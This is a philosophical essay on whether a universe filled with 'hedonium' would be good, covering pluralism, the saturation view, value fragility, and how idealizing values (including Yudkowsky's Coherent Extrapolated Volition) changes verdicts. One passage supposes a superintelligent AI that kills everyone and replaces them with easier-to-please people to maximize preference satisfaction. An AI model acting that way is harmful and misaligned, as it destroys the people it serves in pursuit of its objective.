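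Pummer doesn't explore other kinds of lopsidedness in detail, but he suspects that they won't support rival theories as well as painful lives support hedonism. That seems likely here, because the scholar's life contains something terrible at every moment, whereas hedonium only lacks things, and people are less sure that its value must have a limit. But a limit on the value of pleasure isn't obviously absurd. A woman who has had a million years of bliss might reasonably think that a second million would add less to her life than the first.

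### Combining goods within a life or across a world

A civilization could get around a limit on pleasure in each life by creating more minds, so the pluralist has to decide whether the goods must occur together in the same life or only somewhere in the same universe.

Suppose the goods only have to be in the same universe, and we multiply their total amounts. A civilization can then split its resources between hedonium and rich lives. The product is greatest when about a quarter of the resources go to hedonium, which makes it about 106 times what rich lives alone would give. So a pluralist who considers a universe of pure hedonium worthless would still want to fill about a quarter of the galaxies with it.

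Multiplying totals also implies, oddly, that doubling the resources makes the universe sixteen times as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find views on which value grows faster than resources very implausible, partly because such views can imply that a high risk of extinction is worth accepting for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. Taking the fourth root of the product fixes this. The best mixture is then only about 3.2 times as good as rich lives alone, but it still devotes a quarter of the resources to hedonium.

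If the goods have to occur together within a life, hedonium adds nothing wherever it is. This fits Moore's example, since someone has to be aware of the beautiful object for its beauty to do much good. It also seems right about friendship, because giving friends to somebody in another galaxy doesn't make up for one man's loneliness. Knowledge is less clear, since people may be glad to live in a world where others understand physics even if they don't.

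But requiring every good within each life undervalues simple pleasures. Consider a man with severe dementia who no longer knows his family or achieves anything, but who loves listening to music. If we multiply the goods in his life, his enjoyment is worth nothing, which few pluralists would accept. Suppose they say instead that a point of pleasure in a life with no other goods is worth 1 per cent of a unit of rich life. Hedonium gives 1,000 points for the resources that produce one unit of rich life, so it is worth ten times as much. For hedonium to be worth only 1 per cent as much as the rich life, each point would have to be worth a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

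This is the most serious difficulty for anyone who thinks hedonium is nearly worthless because it lacks other goods. The more value she grants the man's enjoyment, the more she must grant the pleasure of a vast number of equally simple minds. She could say that his earlier life gives his pleasure a meaning that hedonium's lacks, but that wouldn't explain why a happy mouse's pleasure matters. Or she could accept that simple pleasures matter and instead cap the total value of pleasure across the universe, in which case hedonium would be a poor future but not a nearly worthless one.

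Complementary goods don't rule out a repetitive universe either. A commenter on MacAskill's post *The Saturation View* points out that valuable relationships may require people who differ from one another. If so, a civilization couldn't just copy the happiest person, but it could copy a whole community or an improved Earth. The commenter finds this much less disturbing than copies of a single mind.

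### Whether repeated experiences add less

Others would object even to the copied Earths. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill developed from his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with the same enormous number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

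MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but nearly all prominent theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is. Under those theories, raising everyone in Variety to the welfare level of the best-off person would be an improvement. The improved world would have as many people at that level as Homogeneity has. A theory that ranks worlds only by how many people are at each level of welfare must therefore rank the improved world equal to Homogeneity, and Homogeneity above the original Variety.

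The Forethought draft supports variety by describing a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything humanity has known. The moment never happens because the civilization endlessly repeats another that is very slightly better. This feels like a tremendous loss. The draft also notes that copies of Michelangelo's *David* seem to matter less than the original did. In his follow-up post, MacAskill adds that many people want variety within their own lives for its own sake. He argues that utilitarians should then want it across lives too, because they don't regard the boundaries between people as fundamental.

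MacAskill accepts that people who don't share the intuition probably won't be moved. He also discusses Elliott Thornley's objection that going from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the same can be true of protecting nature or art for its own sake. This is a fair reply, and it shows that valuing variety is no stranger than valuing a forest nobody visits. But it gives no reason to think variety matters enough to outweigh an enormous amount of pleasure.

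How much it matters depends on the details of the saturation view. We can picture the view as a wheel on which every point is a type of experience, with similar types close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby. More welfare at a point makes it brighter, but the brightness levels off, and the value of the universe is the total brightness minus a similar total for suffering. A second copy of a blissful experience is worth almost as much as the first, but after a great many copies each new one adds very little. An engineer couldn't avoid this by changing a background color in each copy, because nearly identical experiences light up nearly the same area.

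The Forethought draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The central cell is for barely good experiences, and the other eight are for better ones. A better experience spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and the cells that touch it, and a cell with x units of welfare is worth x/(x + 1). One type can reach at most six cells, so a world with only one type is always worth less than 6, even with a trillion units of welfare. A varied world can approach 9. For example, if the types in the middle of the four sides have 30 units of welfare each, the world is worth about 8.3.

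In this small model, a monoculture can still get almost two-thirds of the maximum value, so hedonium is nowhere near worthless. It does far worse only if each type of experience covers a tiny part of the wheel. The draft favors this version and suggests that a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. A universe with only one type of experience could then be worth less than a trillionth of the best possible one. But the main argument that each type covers so little is the intuition that a nearly perfect universe would need extraordinary diversity. The draft gives a hedonist who doubts that intuition no other reason to think that hedonium's monotony loses so much value.

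The objection that hedonium contains only a tiny range of the possible goods also applies to futures that pluralists like. MacAskill points out that a future full of varied, joyful, human-like lives might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if it left out all the stranger forms of mind. Someone who calls hedonium nearly worthless for this reason may have to say much the same about that future.

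The view can also have the same practical implications as hedonism up to a very large scale. The draft suggests that value may rise almost in proportion to the number of copies until there are trillions of trillions of trillions of them. Up to that point, making more hedonium could be the best use of resources.

Its biggest problem, according to the Forethought draft, is that the badness of suffering levels off too. Once there is enough suffering of one kind, a single life that is barely worth living can outweigh any further amount of it. Letting suffering count in full avoids this, but then a tiny chance of an even greater amount of suffering could outweigh a near-certainty of utopia.

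### Goods in a very large universe

Multiplication, ceilings and the saturation view all allow the value of a new life to depend on what else exists. If the universe is very large, this dependence can almost disappear. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) proves that many theories that don't just add up the value of each life still behave as if they did when there is a large enough "background population" of other lives that exist whatever we do.

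The average view shows how this works. Suppose we can create either 1,000 people with 10 units of welfare each or 10 people with 100 units each. If nobody else exists, the average view favors the 10 people. But if there is also a background population of more than 100 people whose average welfare is 0, it favors the 1,000 people, because their greater total welfare raises the overall average more. In general, as the background population grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view whose threshold is the average welfare of that population.

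The real background population is probably enormous. In the 2020 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas very cautiously estimate that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, or about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. Although these numbers are large compared with the present human population, they are small compared with the number of minds that 20 billion galaxies could support. For the background to be large relative to a choice about hedonium on that scale, it would have to include a great many alien civilizations.

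Tarsney and Thomas consider only theories based on how well off each individual is, but similar reasoning applies to separate goods. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains a million points each of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement, and we multiply the totals to get its overall value. Adding 1,000 points of pleasure raises the product by 0.1 per cent, while adding 1 point of every good raises it by about 0.0004 per cent. Hedonium is still about 250 times as good, as it was under addition, because the rest of the universe already supplies the goods it lacks.

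Ceilings on the whole universe's goods have much the same effect if all four goods are equally abundant. If pleasure is already more common than the others, adding more of it is worth less. With the curve x/(x + 1), if the universe had 20 times as much pleasure as friendship, new pleasure would get only about 1/400 of the weight of new friendship, and hedonium would narrowly lose to the rich civilization, 2.5 to 3. The verdict on hedonium could therefore depend on how much pleasure and friendship there is among aliens we will never meet.

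Tarsney and Thomas object to the common response that we should ignore whatever we can't affect. They argue that it gives up the appealing idea that we should try to make the world as a whole better, and that it can set people with the same values against each other. In their example, Ann and Ben both want to maximize average welfare but count only lives in their own future. Ann chooses between creating one person at welfare 0 now and one at −1 later. Ben then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, that person's life will be over when Ben chooses, so he'll ignore it and create the one person at 6, giving Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will create the three people at 5 to bring up the average, giving her 3.5. So she creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three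 at 5.

A pluralist could instead apply the ceilings only to what humanity adds to the universe. Hedonium would then be worth at most a quarter of the maximum, but rich lives might not do much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that put separate ceilings on good and bad things. Suppose a single star system of free and happy people gets at least halfway to the ceiling on good things, and equal amounts of good and bad count equally. If one part in 10²² of a universe-spanning civilization's resources, or one star system's worth, went to bad things, even a rich civilization would be worth at most half the maximum. Hedonium that never malfunctioned could stay close to a quarter. If misery counted for twice as much, the rich civilization would be worth nothing at best. The pluralist can avoid this by subtracting the bad things from the good before applying the ceiling.

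Distant aliens don't affect a rule that requires each life to contain all the goods, because their friendships don't make a hedonium mind any less alone. They can affect the saturation view. In an infinite universe, every type of experience might already exist in infinite numbers, and on the simplest version of the view nothing we did would then make any difference. On the version preferred in the Forethought draft, further experiences still add an infinitesimal amount of value. If the universe is large but finite, the value of adding an experience depends on how common that type already is. A civilization that expected most others to make hedonium would then have a reason to make something else.

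## Other single-value worlds, and disagreement among hedonists

If satisfied preferences, beauty or worship were the only good, and more of it were always better, the best future would be devoted to that good as completely as hedonium is to pleasure. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might prefer a universe with nobody in it. People with all these views could still agree about most everyday matters today.

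### Satisfied preferences

Preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, usually gives the same advice as hedonism because people tend to enjoy getting what they want. Where the two differ, preference utilitarianism often seems more respectful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives the examples of a monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling and a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become more cheerful. A preference utilitarian can leave them alone, but a hedonist may have to wish they would change.

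Maximizing preference satisfaction becomes a problem when somebody can create preferences as well as satisfy them. In May 2007, a contributor to Felicifa, an online community for utilitarians, asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* develops this worry by imagining a superintelligent AI that maximizes the satisfaction of everyone who ever exists. It might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to please, or it might persuade us to like the universe as it is.

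Suppose that curing a woman's blindness takes the same resources as making a million tiny minds, each of which desperately wants two and two to make four, and so gets what it wants immediately and forever. A preference utilitarian who simply adds up satisfied preferences would leave the woman blind. The minds might feel no pleasure at all, so a hedonist could think a universe of them worthless.

One way to avoid this is to count only the preferences that people already have. The blogger niplav warns that this may not be enough, because someone might already want as many physical copies of that very preference as possible. Other people's wishes would compete with this one, but few of them are about distant galaxies, so a single eccentric could determine how most of the universe is used.

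Another way is to say that satisfying a preference is good but creating a satisfied one is neutral. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* calls such views preference-affecting, and notes that on these views, manipulating someone into new attitudes can be worse for her even if she ends up more satisfied. Creating the million minds then adds no value, so the woman gets her sight. But this view gives no reason to put anything in an empty galaxy unless someone who exists wants something there.

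### Beauty and worship

Someone who thinks beauty is good in itself will want to save an old wood from developers. A hedonist will often agree, because people enjoy walking there, but may not if nobody ever visits. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, suggests that nature or beauty might be valuable without being good for anyone. If so, and if more beauty is always better, the best use of a galaxy could be a huge sculpture that nobody sees.

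If the galaxy is more beautiful as it is, it could also be best to leave it alone. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that for some environmentalists, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as an eternal nature preserve. Anyone who agrees with Moore that beauty is worth little if no one appreciates it would want galaxies of minds that do nothing but admire it.

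Adding other values to a theory doesn't necessarily make it safer for people who already exist. Knutsson describes a pluralist who values beauty and well-being and thinks people should be courageous. If this pluralist could courageously destroy the world and replace it with a happier and more beautiful one, the theory seems to require it.

Believers and utilitarians agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that religious morality, taken far enough, would have everyone spend all their time in giant cubes of semiprecious stones, singing songs of praise. He thinks a universe of euphoric nervous tissue would be "completely abominable" from a religious point of view.

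His example is a caricature, since few believers think that more praise is always better. Some religions, for example, set aside only one day in seven for prayer. Many believers would also say that praise means little from a creature built to sing. A believer would have to accept something like the hedonist's premises about adding, copying and constant returns to endorse filling the universe with choirs.

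### The empty world

Karl Popper proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering rather than the most happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), Smart replied with the example of a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, people will certainly suffer before they die. A strict negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimize suffering, must therefore say that the ruler has a duty to use the weapon.

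Smart admitted that Popper's principle has an advantage in politics because people agree more readily about evils than about goods. Neighbors who can't agree on what makes a good life will all help a man who is having a heart attack. Popper also had principles against intolerance and tyranny, which might forbid the ruler to use the weapon. Smart thought these principles could be justified by their results, since even a benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run. But that justification wouldn't apply if the ruler used the weapon, because no one would be left to suffer.

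Knutsson answers that classical utilitarians face the same problem, because their view can require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. Suppose the people alive now will have 10 units of pleasure and 2 of suffering, while their replacements would have 100 and 20. A classical utilitarian would replace them, since the balance rises from 8 to 80. A negative utilitarian with only these two options would refuse, because suffering would rise from 2 to 20. Knutsson also thinks killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, is less objectionable than killing to create happiness.

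That is a reasonable point about killing, but it doesn't show that an empty universe is as good as a blissful one. For that, Knutsson relies on the claim that positive well-being doesn't exist. When he says it was good for somebody to recover from an illness, he means only that she would otherwise have been worse off. This explains the value of medicine and most charity. It is less convincing as an explanation of why it is good for a perfectly content woman to hear a wonderful joke, unless she was missing something beforehand.

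### Why the same neighbors would build different worlds

Imagine that five neighbors each hold one of these views, and a clinic asks them for money to restore a villager's sight. They all give, for different reasons:

| The only thing that matters | Why the neighbor gives | What the neighbor would do with an empty galaxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | The villager will enjoy life more | Turn it into hedonium |
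| Satisfied preferences | She wants to see | Fill it with minds that are easy to satisfy |
| Appreciated beauty | She will be able to see the hills | Fill it with minds that admire beautiful things |
| Worship | She will be able to read scripture | Fill it with choirs |
| Absence of suffering | Blindness frustrates and endangers her | Leave it empty |

After many years of such decisions, they might still not know that their values differ. To explain how, Alexander imagines a child learning what "happy" means. Her father says that a millionaire with a loving family is happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in chronic pain is not. She can't tell from these examples whether happiness is satisfaction with life or positive emotion, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither.

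The difference matters in less obvious cases. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel. Two people who have both learned the word "happy" may therefore disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans. Alexander suggests that the two might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice that they mean slightly different things. He thinks we learn morality in much the same way.

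Small differences like this don't have to matter much at the extremes. In Alexander's first example, the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip, but still has a very strong one. If two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, an option that is far above average on one will typically be 90 per cent as far above average on the other. People could probably accept each other's ideal futures if that were all they lost.

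But Alexander doubts that moral theories work like this, and compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all follow the same route. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

The extremal Goodhart argument tries to explain why the lines would separate so sharply. It is named after Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. For example, an exam score is a good guide to what students know if they prepare by studying. But if a student considers every way of getting the highest score, the best may be to steal the answers, which teaches her nothing.

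Carlsmith applies the argument to values in *An even deeper atheism* (2024):

1. Two slightly different value systems can give similar scores to the options in a limited range.
2. Extreme optimization searches a much larger range of options.
3. In this larger range, the two scores are no longer correlated.
4. So if an option is the best on one system, we should expect it to score no better on the other than an option picked at random.

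A random arrangement of matter would be worthless on most people's values, so they should expect a future that somebody else has optimized to be worth almost nothing to them. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because we need to know much more about when and why the correlation breaks down, so the premise in doubt is the third.

Pleasure and satisfied preferences mostly rise together today, but a civilization that could design minds might find that pursuing one interferes with the other. Forethought suggests that a life optimized for pleasure might become more like undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. A preference utilitarian could then think this life was getting worse while a hedonist thought it was getting better.

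The researcher Katja Grace has challenged some of the examples people use to support the argument. *An even deeper atheism* reports her point that one could call human faces "fragile" because a face looks wrong without a nose. But AI systems that learn to imitate photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. Yudkowsky's futures without boredom or consciousness each lack an entire ingredient, while two people who learned their values from the same ordinary life may differ much less drastically.

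Alexander adds that the lines can separate within one person. His intuition is to follow all of them at once, so he finds it repugnant to follow any one to the end. This may be part of the reason hedonium doesn't appeal to people. If someone would be just as repelled by endless choirs, or by minds thrilled about arithmetic, they learn very little from their reaction to hedonium about whether pleasure is the only good. Alexander says the separation is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. Those who believe in independent moral facts should simply do what is right, though they may have only the same familiar cases to learn from.

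### Which hedonium?

Hedonists may also disagree about what to build. Carlsmith asks what would stop classical utilitarians from splitting, after reflection, into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. One group would want to fill the universe with hedonium-1 and another with hedonium-2, and each might consider the other's universe nearly worthless. He credits the example to Shulman.

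Forethought calls the choices that a theory leaves open its "free parameters". Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to decide what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce them most efficiently.

Pleasures vary so much that it is hard to say which experience is best. Parfit compared quenching a strong thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality that they all share. A hedonist might reply that the best experience is the one a mind is most strongly drawn to. But Forethought notes that some drug users strongly desire experiences that they don't value, and that experimenters have made mice strongly desire painful stimuli. People also value some experiences that they would normally avoid, such as exhausting exercise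 and sad films. A hedonist can still define pleasure as attraction, but others, such as Rawlette, say that it is a felt quality, so they may choose different experiences to copy.

The right size of mind depends on how we measure its pleasure. Suppose Ruth thinks that a mind's pleasure increases with the square of its size, because a larger mind has many more connections between its parts. Omar thinks that every blissful mind counts the same. If their computer could run either one enormous mind or a million small ones, Ruth would choose the enormous mind and Omar would choose the small ones.

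| | One enormous mind | A million small minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure, as Ruth measures it | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pleasure, as Omar measures it | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Each of them thinks the other's choice wastes all but a millionth of the possible pleasure. They might never have discovered this disagreement by discussing people, whose brains are all roughly the same size. Ruth's enormous mind resembles what Nozick called a utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that some digital minds could be like this.

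Ruth and Omar might also disagree about the physical process. If Omar thinks that only certain kinds of biological tissue can feel anything, he will expect Ruth's computer to contain no pleasure. This looks like a factual question, and if it is, full information would settle it. But some people doubt that there is always a fact about whether a machine has feelings. If they are right, Ruth and Omar have to decide what to count as pleasure, even if they know everything about the machine.

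If having an experience reveals its value, anyone who had the best experience would recognize it as the best, and hedonists could agree on what to make. Forethought thinks this view has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it. Even if it is true, the best experiences might be so alien that a human couldn't have them and remain human, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be a person without ceasing to be a bat. In that case, Ruth and Omar couldn't simply try hedonium-1 and hedonium-2 and compare them.

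If no such facts exist, they can rely only on their shared human preferences, and Forethought compares this to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, since two people who are both looking for bliss aren't choosing at random. If hedonium-1 and hedonium-2 differ only in how serene they are, each group might think the other's universe was 90 per cent as good as its own, which is a much less serious difference than the one between Ruth and Omar.

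### When small differences matter

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimized hard for one value system will be poor by the standards of a slightly different one. For example, Yudkowsky, as quoted by Carlsmith, claims that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to change it, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly.

This is different from claiming that people would still disagree after ideal reflection. If everyone eventually agreed with Ruth, her values would still be fragile, because a machine that followed Omar's measure by mistake would lose nearly everything she cared about.

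People with different values can also share an ideal future. Imagine two sisters who reflect for a thousand years and still disagree about whether friendship matters more than knowledge. If both think the value of each good has a limit, and one galaxy is enough to reach both limits, then the same future is best by both sisters' values. People should expect to dislike each other's ideal futures only if their values still differ after reflection and those differences matter a great deal when the values are optimized.

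Values that are easy to satisfy are often not fragile. A man who only wants at least one cathedral to survive would be happy in a universe that someone else had filled with cathedrals. The person who filled it would be very disappointed with just one, so value fragility can hold in one direction and not the other.

Concern for other people's values can help too, but a little concern may have no effect. Suppose a hedonist gives her neighbor's values 1 per cent as much weight as her own, and her view is linear. Each galaxy of hedonium is worth 1 to her, and each galaxy arranged as her neighbor would like is worth 0.01, so she gives him nothing. If she instead feels obliged to give him 1 per cent of the galaxies, he gets everything he could want if one star system would satisfy him, but only 1 per cent of the best possible future if his view is linear too. (He might get more by trading with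 her.)

Some readers of the Forethought essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. Forethought replies that reflection may change everyone enormously, and compares this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. That is a good reason not to count on people caring about what others want after reflection, but it doesn't show that they would stop caring.

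Values that focus on avoiding bad things are another exception. For a strict negative utilitarian, hedonium, unseen sculptures and bare rock are all equally good, as long as nothing suffers. A negative utilitarian has little to fear from extremal Goodhart, because a random arrangement of matter probably contains no suffering. A classical utilitarian, however, would see an empty universe as a total loss. Carlsmith notes that at the extreme, classical utilitarians seek bliss and negative utilitarians seek nothingness, even though the two groups often think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities.

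None of these exceptions applies to Ruth and Omar, because both want all the resources, neither cares about the other's measure of pleasure, and neither would be content with a universe that merely contained no pain. Omar agrees with Ruth that pleasure is the only good, but he would have much more reason to regret her universe than a pluralist who puts a ceiling on each good, since her universe could at least reach the pluralist's ceiling on pleasure.

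## How the method of idealization changes the verdict

Ruth and Omar began by agreeing that pleasure is the only good. Most people start with values that fit together less neatly. Nadia, a vet, thinks that pleasure matters equally wherever it occurs, and that more of it is always better. She also cares about her friends for their own sake, likes simple principles, and feels that a universe of hedonium would be a terrible waste. She can't keep all of these views unchanged. Idealization is meant to make them consistent, but depending on the method, it could make her a hedonist or a pluralist.

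### Knowing all the facts

One way to idealize Nadia is to give her information. Carlsmith's example is Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Nadia could likewise lose interest in hedonium if she learned that the hardware feels nothing, or become more interested if she learned that it feels more than any person can.

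Facts about Nadia herself could matter too. Carlsmith describes Betty, who passionately supports a cause but would reject her feelings if she realized they came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. Nadia might discover that she dislikes hedonium only because she pictures herself being bored, which would push her towards it. Or she might discover that she took up hedonist ideas to impress a clever friend, which would push her away from it.

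Even if she knew everything, she would still have to decide how much friendship is worth compared with bliss. Carlsmith points out that if you agree with David Hume that you can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, you shouldn't expect to manage it with a complete set of facts either.

Philosophers also disagree about how much an idealized person needs to know. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Bernard Williams required only that she have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required perfectly accurate powers of imagination. Nadia has never felt anything like the bliss of hedonium. Williams could still accept her verdict if she believed nothing false about it. Lewis would require her to imagine the bliss exactly as it is, which might change her mind.

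Full information wouldn't fit in a human head, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favorite world is full of complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Joe would rather make a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

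A hedonist should find this as worrying as a pluralist does, because a world without consciousness contains no pleasure. She could start the process wanting hedonium and end up wanting something she now considers worthless.

By definition, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe after becoming him, but it isn't clear why this should settle what Joe ought to want now. Carlsmith asks whether you should consult a galaxy-brained version of your dog before deciding to have it put down. Nadia makes such decisions every week, and she would surely think about the actual dog's pain instead. Unlike dogs, people already wonder what they would think if they understood more. This gives Nadia a reason to listen to a somewhat wiser version of herself, but no way to know at what point that version becomes a stranger to her.

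### Trying the bliss machine

Nadia could also learn about bliss by feeling it. Under Mill's test of competent judges, as Sobel states it, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her, whatever its other features.

It may be impossible to be fully acquainted with everything. In earlier work, Sobel pointed out that someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a kiss would have been like as her first. Nadia has the same problem. If she tries bliss after forty years of friendship, she learns how it feels to someone who has had friends, but a hedonium mind has never had any. If she tries it before making any friends, friendship may seem dull afterwards.

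Carlsmith's main example, which Shulman suggested to him, makes the difficulty worse. Suppose that people who spend time in bliss machines often come to see the experience as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These are the same kind of signals that travel, good food and love produce. You learn that the machine would change your mind too, though you now value other things more. Should the process of idealizing your values include using the machine?

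Nadia's verdict may depend entirely on the answer. If she uses the machine, she will probably become an advocate of hedonium, and if she doesn't, she may well remain a pluralist. She can predict what she would conclude after using the machine and still not know whether to trust that conclusion. This problem differs from the one raised by Nozick's experience machine, which was whether she would want such a life.

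She might have learned something. A person who has never heard music could easily underrate it, and if she changed her mind after first hearing an orchestra, nobody would call that an addiction. But people who become dependent on a drug also change their minds about what matters, and their families don't usually trust their new judgment about how to live.

Carlsmith and Shulman discussed one possible test, which is whether the same process could have persuaded Nadia of anything. If technicians could attach the reward to eating bricks and make her rank that highest, her new opinion of bliss would look less like a discovery. But Nadia would also have loved a different family if she had grown up in one, and she doesn't see that as a reason to stop loving her own. The test can also miss bad influences. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns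 altruists into egoists. Its effect depends on its content, so it could not persuade readers of just anything, yet an altruist might still regard reading it as brainwashing.

The machine both shows Nadia what bliss feels like and strengthens her desire for more. A second machine could produce the same bliss, combined with a drug that prevents any lasting change in her desires. If she still ranked bliss above friendship afterward, that would look much more like insight. Even a hedonist who thinks pleasure consists in being drawn to an experience could accept this experiment, because Nadia would feel drawn to the bliss while it lasted.

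But a pluralist can't apply this standard only to bliss. Nadia's attachment to her friends also grew stronger because she enjoyed their company. If idealization removes every desire that reward has strengthened, it may remove much of her love for her friends and leave her with few values. We could let her use the original machine and then spend time away from it before giving her verdict. But she may still crave it after a day, and after ten years she may have forgotten what it was like.

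### Balancing intuitions against principles

Reflective equilibrium is the method many philosophers use to settle such conflicts. Nadia would compare her judgements about particular cases with her general principles, and revise whichever seemed less secure until they all fitted together. Suppose she holds these convictions, with strengths out of 10:

- A universe of hedonium would be a terrible waste (strength 4).
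- Twice as much pleasure is always twice as good (strength 5).
- No number of years as a contented oyster could be better than Haydn's life (strength 6).

The principle about pleasure conflicts with both of the other convictions. If Nadia gives up the weaker conviction whenever she notices a conflict, the result depends on which conflict she notices first.

| What she considers first | What she gives up first | What she gives up next | Her view of hedonium |
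| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonium | Her belief that it would be a waste | The principle about pleasure, when she considers the oyster | No remaining objection |
| The oyster | The principle about pleasure | Nothing | A terrible waste |

She could avoid this problem by reconsidering the beliefs she has dropped. Once she had given up the principle about pleasure, she could return to her objection to hedonium. Carlsmith worries that the order in which people read books and have experiences may affect their values even if everyone eventually reads and experiences everything, and some of those effects might be much harder to undo.

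Nadia also has to decide how much simplicity counts. Suppose we add up the strengths of the convictions that each theory preserves. Hedonism preserves only the principle about pleasure, for a score of 5, while her pluralism preserves the other two convictions, for a score of 10. Hedonism wins if its simplicity is worth more than 5 points. If there are no independent facts about value, nothing outside her own values determines how many points she should give it. Using the bliss machine first could also change the result. If it raised her confidence in the principle about pleasure from 5 to 12, hedonism would win without any bonus for simplicity.

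These scores make her values look more definite than they are. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* remarks that nobody has values written on the inside of their skull, and that working out what someone values requires choices, such as what to do when they say different things at different times. If Nadia rates her objection to hedonium at 4 on Monday and 7 on Friday, someone has to decide which rating to use.

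### Extrapolating everyone together

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a first task for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what all of humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

The clause about the people we wish we were could decide whether Nadia uses the bliss machine. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hates Steve and so wants to kill him, but Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. Similarly, Nadia's extrapolated self might use the machine if she wishes she were less squeamish about pleasure, but might avoid it if she wishes she were a more devoted friend.

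Yudkowsky also tried to limit the influence of selves like galaxy Joe. He measures "distance" by how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our incomprehensibly distant selves will value cheesecake enormously. He thinks this is a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, a prediction that our distant selves will love hedonium wouldn't justify converting the galaxies now, but it might justify keeping the option open.

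Yudkowsky's original rules also made it easier to block a wish than to act on it. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might fail because 10 per cent had a strong and clear preference against it. So a firmly opposed minority might be able to stop hedonium even if most people drifted towards it. But Yudkowsky changed his mind within two days, and he says in the same document that such rules may not belong in the AI's starting design because they could make it too hard to improve on whatever the programmers first wrote.

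Growing up further together might bring people's values closer, since friends influence one another, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to any particular answer. If everyone Nadia knew used bliss machines, they might all agree that bliss was best, while a society that had banned the machines might agree on something else. Where people's wishes remained too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop safely rather than guess.

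### Why correct anyone's values?

All these procedures change what Nadia wants, supposedly for the better. Subjectivists hold that things are good for her because of her own attitudes, so it is odd for them to want to correct those attitudes. The philosopher David Enoch raises this objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel summarizes and answers.

Enoch compares idealization to repairing a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because there is a fact about what time it is, and a better watch will show it more accurately. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and replacing it would be pointless. If Nadia's desires make things good for her, improving them seems pointless for the same reason. Subjectivists could instead count her actual desires, but some of those would be for things that obviously won't benefit her, such as marrying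 a high school sweetheart with whom she would be miserable.

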